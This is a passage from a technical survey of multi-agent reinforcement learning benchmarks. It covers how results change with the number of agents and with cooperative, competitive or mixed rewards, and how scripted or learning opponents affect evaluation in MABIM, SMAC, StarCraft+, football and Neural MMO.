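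Once the warehouse fills up, the agents do affect each other, but each has only a small effect on any other agent. Suppose the same quantity of each of N products arrives, and the warehouse has room for a fraction f of the total, so it accepts that fraction of every delivery. If one extra unit of one product arrives, each of the other products loses about f/N units of accepted stock (ignoring rounding). If half of the goods fit, that loss is 0.0025 units with 200 products and 0.00025 with 2,000. The combined loss is about half a unit in both cases.

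An agent in this position needs to predict only how crowded the warehouse will be, which is one number however many products there are, and can ignore what each product is doing. Mean-field methods exploit this kind of structure. Hu and colleagues describe them as replacing the individual influences of other agents with statistics about the whole population. The scaling experiments also kept storage at 100 units per product, so adding products did not make space scarcer on average. An algorithm can still fail when agents are only loosely linked, as IPPO did when its profit collapsed at 2,000 products.

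Links between warehouses are much tighter, because a lower warehouse cannot sell goods that the one above it failed to ship. Adding more products does not weaken this dependence. The 6,000-agent task is therefore best pictured as 2,000 chains of three closely linked agents, with the chains loosely connected through storage. SMAC's six zealots blocking a passage depend on each other at least as closely, because one out of place can let the enemy through. Six such agents may be harder to coordinate than hundreds of products in a half-empty warehouse.

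Hu and colleagues observe that, across the field, interactions usually become sparser and more local as populations grow. In MAgent's pursuit game, for instance, predators learn to trap prey together with nearby teammates. Small benchmarks can also overstate how many agents matter. The 2023 football suite includes corner kicks and counterattacks in which the algorithm has to control the whole team, although only a few players may have a critical role. In the IJCAI competition, a team earned full marks for a task even if only one member completed it.

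A benchmark can make agents depend more on one another as their number grows. *COOP$^2$* (2026), a framework for studying cooperation among language-model agents, uses a grid world called CUBE in which teams push weighted blocks into a goal zone. A single setting, which runs from 2 to 256, increases both the team size and the weight of the blocks, so larger teams face work that needs more joint effort. It also enlarges the grid, so if performance falls as the setting rises, the cause could be the number of agents, the heavier blocks or the longer distances.

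### What a table should report

A single column headed "agents" cannot show all this information. The table below therefore describes four specific experiments, giving each count separately, along with the main way agents affect one another.

| Experiment | Capacity | Task size | Controlled agents | Learned policies | Main links between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, full match without control of the goalkeeper | 22 | 22 | 10 | 1 if shared, up to 10 if not | Passing, positioning, one ball |
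| Neural MMO, IJCAI 2022, one entrant with a single network for the whole team | 1,024 | 128, plus scripted characters | 8, arguably 1 | 1 | Combat, scarce food, a team score |
| MABIM, 2,000 products, one warehouse | At least 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Not stated | Storage space |
| MABIM, 200 products, three warehouses, mixed control | At least 6,000 | 600 | 200 | Not stated | Supply along each chain, storage space |

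The last column is the hardest to fill in well, because a description such as "storage space" doesn't show how much the link matters. Researchers could measure this by training each agent separately, with simple fixed rules controlling the others, and then running the trained policies together. If the group does about as well as jointly trained agents, the task is close to a collection of single-agent problems, however many agents it has. If joint training does much better, that would be evidence that the agents have something to learn from each other's presence. A small gap is harder to interpret if joint training went badly, so the test also needs a strong reference score, such as that of the best known ordering rule in MABIM.

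## What changes when the number of agents grows

Adding agents can make a task harder to learn in several ways. The number of joint actions rises, each agent's effect on the result becomes harder to detect, more learners change their behaviour at once, and training takes more memory and time. These difficulties grow at very different rates, and not every task has all of them.

### Where the difficulty comes from

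The number of joint actions grows fastest. A player in Google Research Football has 19 actions, so three players have 19³ = 6,859 joint actions and eleven have about 10¹⁴. An algorithm that stored a separate value for each of the 10¹⁴ would need hundreds of terabytes for a single game state. The five algorithms introduced earlier avoid this. VDN, for example, computes a value for each of a player's own 19 actions, or 209 values for a team of eleven. Exploration is still a problem. If only one joint action in some situation leads to a goal, three players acting at random will choose it about once in 6,859 tries, and eleven players about once in 10¹⁴.

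When a team shares one reward, each agent also has to learn how much of that reward came from its own action, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose the team reward is the sum of N independent contributions that all vary equally. To any one agent, the other N − 1 contributions are noise, with a standard deviation √(N − 1) times that of its own contribution. That factor is about 1.4 for three agents and 45 for 2,000. The number of samples needed to average out the noise is proportional to N − 1, so the team of 2,000 needs about a thousand times as many as the team of three. *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, the lazy agent problem, in which some agents contribute and the rest stay inactive.

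A larger team also has more learners changing the environment for one another. If an agent in MABIM learns to place large orders while the warehouse has room, that experience becomes misleading once the other agents order more. This is a particular problem for algorithms that store and reuse experience. Centralised training helps because the algorithm has access to what the other agents are doing. But Geng and colleagues point out that it also brings back the problem of size, because the combined observations and actions of all agents multiply as the team grows.

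The computation needed for training can grow faster than the number of agents. MADDPG, a popular algorithm with centralised training, gives each agent a critic, a network that estimates value during training. Every critic receives the observations and actions of all n agents, so its input grows in proportion to n. Since there are also n critics, the computation in their first layers grows with n², and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples it.

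Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, restricted each critic to the agent's k nearest neighbours. With k = 2 and three to nine agents on MPE's Simple Spread, this method earned at least as much reward as ordinary MADDPG at every team size. Its advantage was largest with five agents and then shrank. Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect ordinary MADDPG to do better once there are enough agents, because a critic limited to two neighbours ignores more of the team as the team grows. The method also needs a sensible measure of nearness, which exists for particles on a plane but not for products in a warehouse.

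### Sharing a network and averaging the crowd

Parameter sharing reduces the memory and time needed for training. *Phantom* (2022) presents a framework for simulating complex systems and tests it with 60 learning agents in a digital advertising market. With shared policies, training converged in about 8 minutes instead of 22 and used almost 3.5 times less memory. In *High Performance Simulation for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Langham-Lopez, Schmon and Cannon (2022) ran both the simulator and the agents on a graphics card. They trained shared policies within minutes or hours in environments that support thousands to tens of thousands of agents.

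Agents can easily share one network when they are alike. When they differ, the network needs information to tell them apart, such as an identity number or, in MABIM, a product's price, costs and delivery time. It also needs enough capacity to learn all their behaviours. Sharing does not stop agents from disrupting each other's learning, because every update changes all of them at once.

Mean-field methods simplify interactions by replacing the other agents with a summary of the population. The value Q(s, a₁, …, a_N) becomes Q(s, aᵢ, ā), where ā is the average action of the others. With 100 agents and two actions each, there are about 10³⁰ joint actions, but only 101 cases if all that matters is how many agents choose each action.

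Averaging over agents works when they are interchangeable and each has only a small influence. Geng and colleagues describe an extension that sorts agents into several types and averages within each type, so the whole population doesn't have to be alike. The approach suits MABIM's crowded warehouse but not SMAC's six zealots, because their average position doesn't show whether there is a gap in the line.

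### MABIM from 200 to 2,000 products

Yang and colleagues tested scale by running the standard one-warehouse task with 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 products. They trained IPPO and QTRAN at each size and compared them with two traditional stocking rules:

- *Base stock* sets a target level for each product and orders more whenever stock falls below it. The static version calculates the targets once, from the training data. The dynamic version recalculates them at regular intervals from updated sales history.
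- *(s, S)* waits until stock falls to s or lower and then orders enough to bring it up to S, which avoids paying the fixed order fee too often. The static version chooses s and S using the training data. The hindsight version chooses them using the test data, so it has information that no real manager would have.

The table gives profit in thousands. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results.

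| Method | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Mean of 200 and 500 | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base stock, static | 6.29 | 6.93 | 5.64 | 4.48 | 6.61 | 5.84 |
| Base stock, dynamic | 6.32 | 7.71 | 6.37 | 5.58 | 7.02 | 6.50 |
| (s, S), static | 8.18 | 9.09 | 7.92 | 6.69 | 8.64 | 7.97 |
| (s, S), hindsight | 8.81 | 10.13 | 8.85 | 7.97 | 9.47 | 8.94 |
| IPPO | 9.83 | 11.21 | 8.20 | 1.96 | 10.52 | 7.80 |
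| QTRAN | 9.07 | 11.11 | 9.44 | 8.32 | 10.09 | 9.49 |

The maximum number of agents in a benchmark can affect which algorithm looks better. IPPO ranks first on the tasks with up to 500 agents. When the 1,000-product task is included, QTRAN moves ahead, with an average of 9.87 against 9.75 for IPPO. Over all four sizes, QTRAN leads by a wide margin, and IPPO falls below even the static (s, S) rule.

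QTRAN needed more computing resources than IPPO. Its memory use rose from 5.63 GB at 200 products to 44.31 GB at 2,000, and its training time rose from 12.8 to 52.3 hours. Over the same range, IPPO's memory use rose from 3.15 to 19.77 GB and its training time from 11.5 to 31.2 hours. Geng and colleagues write that decentralised methods, in which they include IPPO, face fewer scalability constraints than centralised ones. MABIM's results support this for memory and training time but not for profit, since QTRAN still worked at 2,000 products and IPPO did not.

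Memory use grew almost linearly, by about 22 MB per extra product for QTRAN and 9 MB for IPPO, even though the number of joint actions grows exponentially. At those rates, QTRAN would need roughly 130 GB and IPPO 57 GB for MABIM's largest ready-made task, which has 6,000 agents. Yang and colleagues ran each training job on one A100 graphics card, which has at most 80 GB of memory, so QTRAN would not have fitted without changes.

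### How far to trust the reversal

In the four tasks, adding products changes the product mix as well as the number of agents. All six methods earned more per product with 500 products than with 200, and less with 2,000 than with 500. The traditional rules set their levels for each product separately, so they have no joint policy that becomes harder to learn, but their profit per product still fell by 21% to 35% from 500 to 2,000 products, depending on the rule. The added products may have been less profitable, or they may have sold in larger volumes, which would make 100 units of storage per product a tighter limit.

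Dividing each algorithm's profit by that of the hindsight rule removes much of this effect:

| Profit relative to (s, S) hindsight | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 112% | 111% | 93% | 25% |
| QTRAN | 103% | 110% | 107% | 104% |

After the correction, QTRAN's apparent decline above 500 products almost disappears, which suggests that it came mostly from the product mix rather than the number of agents. IPPO's collapse and the reversal in the averages remain. The correction is imperfect because crowding may affect the hindsight rule and the learning algorithms differently. A cleaner experiment would copy the same 200 products ten times, which would increase the number of agents without changing the product mix.

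Random variation is harder to rule out. Yang and colleagues report neither the number of seeds nor error bars. IPPO's lead at 500 products is less than 1%, so another run could easily reverse it. Its deficit at 2,000 products is far larger, but a single failed run could produce that too. Yang and colleagues also report that QTRAN's training was very unstable. For each algorithm, they tested the model that had done best on separate validation data, so the final scores don't show the full extent of that instability.

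The usual explanations for why learning gets harder with more agents do not fit IPPO's collapse very well. The agents do not share a reward, so credit assignment is not the obstacle, and storage space grew with the number of products.

The training setup may be the cause. Yang and colleagues list one group of settings for each algorithm, with no adjustment for the number of products, and settings that suit 200 products may be poor for 2,000. Both algorithms use the same learning rate, but IPPO accumulates one episode at a time and QTRAN accumulates eight. With only two learning algorithms in the experiment, it is also impossible to tell whether IPPO failed because it estimates value locally, because it is a policy-gradient method, or for some other reason. Running MAPPO, which differs from IPPO mainly in the information available to its critic, would help separate the first two explanations.

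*Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also shows that the number of agents can change how algorithms compare. It runs four learning algorithms in a simulated economy with 10 to 500 agents. With up to 20 agents, SAC (soft actor-critic, which encourages varied actions while it learns) clearly performed best. In larger populations, PPO began to reach similar rewards, although it learned much more slowly. The agents in this experiment all start out identical, so a changing mix of agents cannot explain why SAC's lead disappeared.

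### One, two or three footballers

Kurach and colleagues changed the number of controlled agents while keeping the rest of the task fixed. In their drill with three attackers, the built-in bot moved any attackers the policy did not control. The number of joint actions rose from 19 with one controlled attacker to 361 with two and 6,859 with three. The researchers trained the policy with IMPALA, a policy-gradient algorithm that collects experience on many machines at once.

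| Attackers controlled | Score after 5 million steps | Score after 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 ± 0.23 | 0.68 ± 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 0.81 ± 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |

Controlling one attacker gave the best average score after 5 million steps but the worst after 50 million. A policy that controls more players has more to learn, but it can also find moves that the bot would never make, such as a better-timed run by the player without the ball. The results at 5 million steps overlap a good deal, and controlling two players scored lower than controlling three, so they are weak evidence that each extra player slows learning further. The gap between one and three players at 50 million steps is clearer.

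This experiment, unlike MABIM's, separates the effect of control from the effect of task size. It also shows that conclusions about scale depend on the training budget. The results would favour leaving two of the attackers to the bot after 5 million steps, but the opposite after 50 million. In MABIM, IPPO had not converged at 2,000 products after 5 million iterations, and the published results do not show whether a much longer run would have helped.

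### Battles with up to 100 agents a side

By 2026, researchers were training teams of 100 agents directly instead of training small teams and transferring the result. *SCoUT* (Vora, Puthumanaillam et al., 2026) studies agents that learn to send messages to teammates. Communication also adds choices, and their number grows rapidly with the number of agents. N agents have N(N − 1) possible one-way links, each either on or off, so three agents have 64 possible communication patterns and 20 agents have about 10¹¹⁴.

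SCoUT reduces the problem by sorting the agents into a few overlapping groups, which it revises every ten steps. It uses ten groups for a team of 100. An agent may message anyone, but messages within a group are more likely. The critic estimates one value per group instead of one per agent. To assign credit for a message, SCoUT compares the recipient's predicted value with and without that message.

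Vora and colleagues tested SCoUT on MAgent's Battle task at four sizes, training it for 4 million steps at each. The opposing army followed a policy trained in advance with independent Q-learning. The team with more survivors at the end won. The table gives win rates.

| Method | 20 v 20 | 64 v 64 | 81 v 81 | 100 v 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoUT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ExpoComm, changing links | 0% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
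| ExpoComm, fixed links | 0% | 0% | 60% | 65% |
| Independent Q-learning, no messages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CommFormer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ExpoComm, which spreads messages through a preset pattern of links, did better in the larger battles. A benchmark limited to 20 agents a side would have shown no advantage over having no communication. Vora and colleagues write that earlier methods degrade as the population grows, but that depends on the measure. ExpoComm's win rate held steady from 64 agents a side upwards, while the share of the enemy it eliminated fell from 94% to 75%.

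The smallest battle, with 20 a side, is also less dense, with the two armies initially filling 6.4% of the squares, compared with 8% at the other three sizes. Density therefore changed along with army size, though it may not account for the jump from 0% to 95%.

CommFormer's zeros at 81 and 100 a side partly reflect the computing budget, although it also won nothing in the smaller battles. It uses attention, a technique that weighs every other agent's message, and it was so slow that Vora and colleagues stopped the two largest runs after six days, with about half of the planned training completed at 81 a side and 35% at 100.

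In a second task, Pursuit, teams of 20 to 100 pursuers try to surround evaders that move at random. The full version of SCoUT caught between 88% and 94% of the evaders at every team size. Without the comparison that assigns credit to messages, the rate fell from 72% with 20 pursuers to 18% with 40, then rose to 58% with 100. Without the groups, the rates at those sizes were 57%, 10% and 41%. Crowding may partly explain why both weakened versions did better with 100 pursuers than with 40. The number of pursuers per square more than doubles between the smallest and largest tasks, and crowded pursuers can surround an evader more easily.

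How performance changes with the number of agents also depends on the score used. SCoUT caught every evader in 70% of episodes with 20 pursuers and in none with 100, even though its average catch rate hardly changed. The 100-pursuer task has 40 evaders instead of eight, so at least one is more likely to escape within the 500 steps.

Geng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about size in their survey of about 120 papers. They argue that difficulty depends on the number of agents, how much they rely on each other, how much they need to communicate and how different they are. This is why some small benchmarks are harder to scale than larger ones. The survey appeared in June 2026 but covers work only up to 2024, so it does not include SCoUT.

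### A thousand agents, or a continuous population

Attention can take a lot of computation and memory because it compares every agent with every other. *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) replaces attention with retention, which passes a running summary from one agent to the next. The summary has a fixed size, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of agents. Sable ran with more than a thousand agents while using about as much memory as IPPO. At 512 agents, it processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as the Multi-Agent Transformer, a leading method based on attention.

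Sable also ranked first on 34 of 45 tasks, with ten training runs per task. Those tasks include many familiar small problems, such as warehouse tasks with two and four robots, so the ranking alone does not show how Sable compares at a thousand agents. At the largest scales, Mahjoub and colleagues had to process the agents in chunks, which prevents the encoder from relating every agent's observation to every other's. Sable chooses actions one agent at a time, taking into account the choices already made. This requires a central program during play, whereas MAPPO and QMIX let each agent act alone after training.

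Mean-field games remove individual agents from the calculation. They describe a single representative agent and a distribution μ, which gives the fraction of the population in each state. The agent's reward r(x, a, μ) depends on its own state x, its action a and the crowd. Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench-MFG*, built a benchmark of such games. In one, people choose where to stand along a beach with seven positions and a bar in the middle, and the reward is

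r(x, a, μ) = −c₁|a| − c₂(x − 3)² − αμ(x)

The three terms penalise moving, being far from the bar at position 3, and standing where many others stand. A solution is an equilibrium, a policy that is best for each person given the crowd and that produces that same crowd when everyone follows it. The score is exploitability, the most one person could gain by switching to another policy while everyone else kept theirs. It is zero at an equilibrium.

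A "maximum agents" column doesn't suit this benchmark, because the population is continuous and the computation follows one agent. Size still matters, but it is measured by the number of states. Magnino and colleagues tested eight methods on randomly generated games. Their own method, MF-PSO, keeps a pool of candidate policies and moves them towards the best ones found so far. It had the lowest average exploitability on one type of game with five states, and the highest on both types with 25 states. Those games also differed in structure, but in a separate test they kept the structure fixed and raised the number of states from 10 to 400. At 400 states, MF-PSO's exploitability was about 5.3, while five of the other methods stayed below 0.001.

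*Bench-MFG* also distinguishes games by how agents interact, which the number of agents alone doesn't show. In its no-interaction games, the crowd affects neither rewards nor movement, so the problem reduces to ordinary single-agent learning, much like MABIM with a half-empty warehouse. In other games, the crowd changes the effect of an action. For example, a move may fail because the destination is full, just as a full MABIM warehouse rejects deliveries. The benchmark covers only games with a finite set of states and a population whose distribution no longer changes. Most of its tests give the algorithms the exact rules of the game, so they measure how well a method computes an equilibrium more than how well thousands of agents learn one from experience.

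## Cooperative, competitive and mixed interaction

The "interaction" column of the 2023 comparison describes how the agents' interests relate. The usual definitions depend only on the agents' rewards, where Rᵢ denotes the reward of agent i.

- In a *cooperative* task, all agents receive the same reward, so Rᵢ = Rⱼ for every pair. A Dec-POMDP always has this form.
- In a *competitive* task, the rewards always sum to zero, so one agent can gain only if another loses.
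- A *mixed* task is anything in between.

The rewards from different joint actions show how far two agents' interests agree. If one joint action brings them (4, 4) and another (1, 1), both agents prefer the first. If the choices are (4, −4) and (−1, 1), the agents have opposite preferences. If they are (4, 1), (3, 3) and (0, 0), the agents disagree about which is best, but both want to avoid the last.

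Many games combine cooperation and competition. Two teams can have exactly opposite rewards while the members of each team share theirs, so players cooperate with their teammates and compete against the other team. Even a zero-sum game allows cooperation when it has three or more players, because two of them can work together against another.

### Reward, story and the other side

A game's theme does not reliably show whether its interaction is cooperative, competitive or mixed. SMAC is cooperative, even though it consists of battles and, as Samvelyan and colleagues note, researchers usually treat StarCraft as a competitive problem. Only the allied units learn, and they share one reward. The enemy is controlled by a script that receives no reward, and is mathematically part of the transition function, like the terrain.

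Who controls the other side can therefore change the type without changing the game. The table applies the definitions to five set-ups.

| Set-up | Story | Rewards of the learning agents | Who controls the other side | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | Battle | One reward for the team | A script | Cooperative |
| *StarCraft+*, two learning teams | Battle | One reward per team, with a penalty for both after a draw | A second learning algorithm | Mixed, mostly competitive between teams |
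| Football, one learning team | Match | +1 or −1 per goal, shared | A rule-based bot | Cooperative |
| Football, two learning teams | Match | The same, with opposite signs for the two teams | A second learning algorithm | Competitive between teams |
| MABIM | Stock control | Each agent's own profit | There is no other side | Mixed |

Small details of the reward can change the type of interaction. In *StarCraft+*, Li and colleagues penalise both teams when time runs out, to discourage them from avoiding a fight. Both teams then want to avoid a draw, so their interests are no longer exactly opposite. Football's optional reward for moving the ball forward has a similar effect if both teams receive it, because one team can earn it without the other losing anything.

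Published labels differ partly because researchers classify different things. Yang and colleagues list SMAC and Google Research Football as cooperative only, which fits the usual experiments, in which one team learns. Li and colleagues list both as combining cooperation and competition, which fits the games' stories and, for football, what the software allows.

MABIM is harder to classify because its agents learn from individual rewards but are scored as a team. Each agent's reward is the profit on its own product in its own warehouse, while the benchmark score is the average profit over all products and warehouses, so an action can raise one and lower the other.

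The invented product from earlier sells for 10 and costs 6, with a charge of 3 for each unit the warehouse turns away and 0.4 for each unit of unmet demand. Suppose it shares a large warehouse with many identical products, only half of the arriving goods fit, and every accepted unit sells. If its agent orders ten extra units, about five are accepted and five are rejected. The agent gains 5 × 4.4 from sales (a margin of 4 plus the avoided charge of 0.4 on each unit) and loses 5 × 3 on the rejected units, so its profit rises by 7. The other products together lose five units of space, which costs them 5 × 4.4 + 5 × 3 = 37. The extra order therefore increases the agent's own reward but reduces total profit by 30.

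### Less space in MABIM's warehouse

Yang and colleagues tested competition in the standard 200-product task by cutting warehouse capacity from 100 units per product to 50 and then 25.

| Method | 100 units | 50 units | 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base stock, static | 6.29 | 5.01 | −7.40 |
| Base stock, dynamic | 6.32 | 3.64 | 1.42 |
| (s, S), static | 8.18 | 6.13 | 3.32 |
| (s, S), hindsight | 8.81 | 7.06 | 4.55 |
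| IPPO | 9.83 | 6.46 | −1.90 |
| QTRAN | 9.07 | 6.74 | 2.04 |

In the largest warehouse, both learning algorithms, IPPO and QTRAN, beat every stocking rule. In the smallest, IPPO loses money and QTRAN earns less than the static (s, S) rule. QTRAN degrades far less than IPPO, going from 103% of the hindsight rule's profit in the largest warehouse to 45% in the smallest.

According to Yang and colleagues, IPPO responded to the smaller warehouse by ordering less, perhaps to avoid short-term losses. The static base-stock rule kept ordering as before and incurred overflow costs. IPPO's failure therefore differs from the one that selfish rewards would cause in the worked example.

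The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because a smaller warehouse both makes the agents compete harder and limits how much anyone can sell. Even the hindsight rule loses almost half of its profit. A more direct test would keep the warehouse the same size and train the agents twice, once on their own profits and once on the average profit. If the agents did much better when trained on the average, conflicting interests would be a likely cause of the losses.

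### Two and three warehouses in a chain

To test cooperation, Yang and colleagues lengthened the supply chain. Each agent was still rewarded with its own profit, so "cooperation" here means that the agents depended on one another, not that they shared a reward. Yang and colleagues also tried hybrids in which IPPO or QTRAN controlled only the warehouse furthest from the customers and a base-stock rule controlled the rest.

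| Method | Two warehouses | Three warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Base stock, static | 9.15 | 8.45 |
| Base stock, dynamic | 7.76 | 7.74 |
| (s, S), static | 9.10 | 7.92 |
| (s, S), hindsight | 9.68 | 8.27 |
| IPPO | 6.72 | 4.25 |
| IPPO with base stock | 9.86 | 10.14 |
| QTRAN | 9.88 | 8.09 |
| QTRAN with base stock | 10.54 | 9.18 |

Both hybrids beat their pure versions at both chain lengths. The gain is largest for IPPO with three warehouses, where using a simple rule for two of them more than doubles the profit. The best method changes from QTRAN with base stock in the two-warehouse chain to IPPO with base stock in the three-warehouse chain. With two warehouses, pure QTRAN still earns slightly more than the IPPO hybrid.

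Pure IPPO met only a small part of the demand. Yang and colleagues attribute this to poor exchange of information between warehouses, and suggest that learning works well within one warehouse but less well when agents face both kinds of interaction. Another possible cause is that the upper warehouse's demand consists of the lower warehouse's orders, which keep shifting while the lower one is still learning. A fixed base-stock rule makes those orders more predictable. The hybrids also have fewer learning agents, 200 instead of 400 or 600. Reversing the hybrid, so that the learning algorithm controlled the warehouse nearest the customers, would help to separate these explanations.

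### How agents beat a script

When a script controls the opponent, training searches for the policy that wins most often against that one fixed opponent. The best such policy may depend on a mistake that only this opponent makes. Its win rate correctly measures performance against the script, but may be a poor predictor of its win rate against any other opponent.

SMAC's enemy has a very narrow range of behaviour. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), who built *SMAClite*, a lightweight copy of the benchmark, tested the original enemy on three maps. When they changed its difficulty setting and held the random seed fixed, agents that acted at random earned the same rewards to at least ten decimal places. Removing the computer player altogether also made no difference. On those maps, the enemy's only instruction is the advance-and-attack order in the map file. The "very difficult" AI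 setting that some papers report therefore had no effect in these tests.

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that enemy units sometimes reach their destination, see nobody and get stuck there. On a map where eight units face nine, many trained teams learn to exploit this by hiding first, then attacking the stranded enemies one at a time. The tactic is effective, but it would not work against an opponent that went looking for the hidden units.

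To measure how much agents depend on one opponent, Deng and colleagues wrote two simple enemy scripts for a battle of ten marines against eleven, one that attacks the nearest target and one that attacks the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO learned to win all or nearly all battles against either script within 2 million steps. When the enemy used one of the two scripts at random, QMIX won 37% of battles and MAPPO won 39%.

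Against the first script, a wounded marine should step back so that the enemy shoots at someone else, but against the second it should step forward and draw fire while its teammates attack. A team that does not know which script it faces has to work it out during the battle. The short training run may explain some of the drop, since QMIX reached 68% and MAPPO 57% within 10 million steps on *SMAC-Hard*'s own version of this map.

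*SMAC-Hard* replaces SMAC's enemy with a mixture of scripts that a language model helped to write. Deng and colleagues trained one set of policies against the new scripts and another against the original enemy, then tested both against the new scripts. The table gives MAPPO's win rates on five of the 23 maps.

| Map | Trained against the new scripts | Trained against the original enemy |
|---|---|---|
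| 8 marines v 8 | 64% | 5% |
| 25 marines v 25 | 46% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots a side | 87% | 12% |
| 3 stalkers v 5 zealots | 94% | 54% |
| 2 marines v 1 zealot | 0% | 0% |

The comparison in each row matters more than the second column alone. Training against the new scripts did not help in the last row either, so the zero there reflects a harder task rather than dependence on the old enemy. In the original game, the zealot switches between marines as they take turns shooting. The new zealot keeps chasing one marine, which has to run without a mistake while the other shoots.

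The stalkers transfer best because they can hardly beat five zealots without learning to kite, and kiting works against many enemies. Deng and colleagues say that transfer improves as the number of zealots rises from three to five. MAPPO's win rate does rise (41%, 45% and 54%), but the win rate of HAPPO, a related algorithm, falls from 37% to zero.

Later work uses these harder opponents. *MARPO* (2025) tests a new policy-optimisation algorithm on both SMAC and *SMAC-Hard*. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the mixed scripts among its tests. *SLICR* (2026) adds frozen teams trained by learning algorithms, and reserves some opponents for testing.

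### Algorithm against algorithm in StarCraft+

In *StarCraft+*, Li and colleagues place the two teams symmetrically and mirror their observations, so that neither side has a better starting position. They compare eight algorithms in two modes. The algorithms include VDN, QMIX and QTRAN but not IPPO or MAPPO.

In the paired mode, both teams learn at the same time for 10 million steps. Each of the eight algorithms plays against every other and against a copy of itself, on seven maps with equal armies. For most of training, DOP, a policy-gradient algorithm that splits the team value among agents, led on four maps and QMIX led on two. QTRAN was clearly weaker than VDN and QMIX, although it was the more robust of the two learning algorithms in MABIM's smallest warehouse.

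In SMAC, all algorithms' win rates can approach 100%, but in the paired mode every win is a loss for another algorithm, so the average over all eight cannot exceed 50%, even if they all improve. The win-rate curves also fluctuate because each team keeps adapting to the other, so a falling win rate may mean that the opponent improved rather than that the team got worse.

A disadvantage is also much harder to overcome against opponents that learn. Li and colleagues gave six marines to COMA, which had performed worst on the equal maps, and five to each of the other algorithms in turn. Almost all of the others failed, including DOP. In *SMAC-Hard*'s simpler experiment, QMIX and MAPPO almost always beat a larger army that followed one script. The handicap was smaller, with ten marines against eleven instead of five against six, but success against a larger scripted army need not carry over to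 an opponent that learns.

In the mixed mode, one algorithm learns for 2 million steps against nine fixed opponents, eight trained models and the built-in AI. The simulator picks one at random for each battle. Progress is steadier, and DOP eventually wins about 80% of its battles on average across ten maps. With five marines against six, no algorithm wins more than half of its battles.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the kind of opponent used in training has a lasting effect. They trained each algorithm in the paired mode, in the mixed mode and against the built-in AI, which gave 24 models per map. Models from the first two modes played against models trained only on the built-in AI, and won more often than they lost. Models from the paired mode did slightly better than those from the mixed mode. This test is a form of *cross-play*, in which policies from separate training runs first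 play each other in the test. Its results are better evidence of general skill than the paired results, because two teams that train together can specialise in beating each other.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Cross-play produces a table of results, and turning it into a ranking can be impossible. Consider three algorithms with these win rates for the row against the column:

| | A | B | C |
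|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Results in competitive games can be *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, agent A may beat B in 70% of games, B may beat C in 70%, and C may beat A in 70%. If a benchmark uses C as its only opponent, B scores 70% and A scores 30%, so B looks far better even though it usually loses to A.

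Testing against a population of opponents avoids relying on a single one, but the ranking still depends on how common each opponent is. If A, B and C are equally common, each averages 50%. In a pool of six Bs, two As and two Cs, A comes first with 58%. If the numbers of Bs and Cs are swapped, B comes first with 58%. Someone can therefore change the winner by entering more copies of a losing algorithm.

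Rating systems such as Elo cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Elo gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If the favourite's win rate is the same in each pairing and every pair plays equally often, all three players get the same rating, and Elo wrongly predicts an even match for every pair. Publishing the full table of head-to-head results shows which players beat which.

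Neural MMO's combat rules contain a cycle of this kind. Liu and colleagues explain that melee attacks beat ranged ones, ranged attacks beat magic, and magic beats melee, with the stronger style doing 1.5 times the damage. This makes cycles between policies possible but does not guarantee them, since success also depends on finding food, moving around and choosing fights. With 16 teams on one map, the result between any two teams also depends on what the other 14 do.

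### What the Neural MMO contests found

Entrants in the contests faced both fixed opponents and a changing population, so researchers can compare the two. In the 2022 IJCAI contest, each policy first played three sets of built-in opponents of increasing strength, and then policies from other entrants. Chen and colleagues report that some entrants who ranked high against the first two sets could not keep their advantage against one another, and interpret this as overfitting. But top scores against the third and strongest set were similar to those in the final matches between entrants, so fixed opponents can be useful for evaluation if they are strong enough.

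The organisers ranked policies in matches between entrants using TrueSkill, a rating system that accounts for the finishing order of all 16 teams. Each policy played about 1,000 matches in the final evaluation. Chen and colleagues rejected the average score because it depends on which opponents a policy faces. A policy that easily beats weak opponents and loses to strong ones can also have the same average as one that does fairly well against everybody. TrueSkill corrects for the strength of the opponents, but still gives each policy only one overall skill rating.

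In the next contest, at NeurIPS 2022, ranks changed more between sets of opponents. Liu and colleagues report that the same entrant won against every set, but most others moved up or down. One policy did well against the scripted opponents but poorly against the trained opponents and the other entrants. Hand-written entries were quick to develop but were too closely adapted to the built-in opponents.

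The winner's success also depended on how the other teams played. A team earned up to 10 points for surviving longest and half a point for each agent it defeated, so most teams played cautiously. The winning team fought aggressively and grew stronger than its cautious opponents, so they could not beat it when a fight became unavoidable. The same policy might have done worse if all sixteen teams had fought aggressively.

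The 2023 contest also tested agents on unfamiliar tasks, as well as unfamiliar maps and opponents. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,297 training tasks and 63 test tasks. The overlap between the two sets is 22.3% if only the kind of condition has to match, and 2.1% if details such as the item or level have to match too. Each agent had its own task and received no credit for helping others, so the interaction was mixed. Both winning teams disabled the actions for giving away items and gold.

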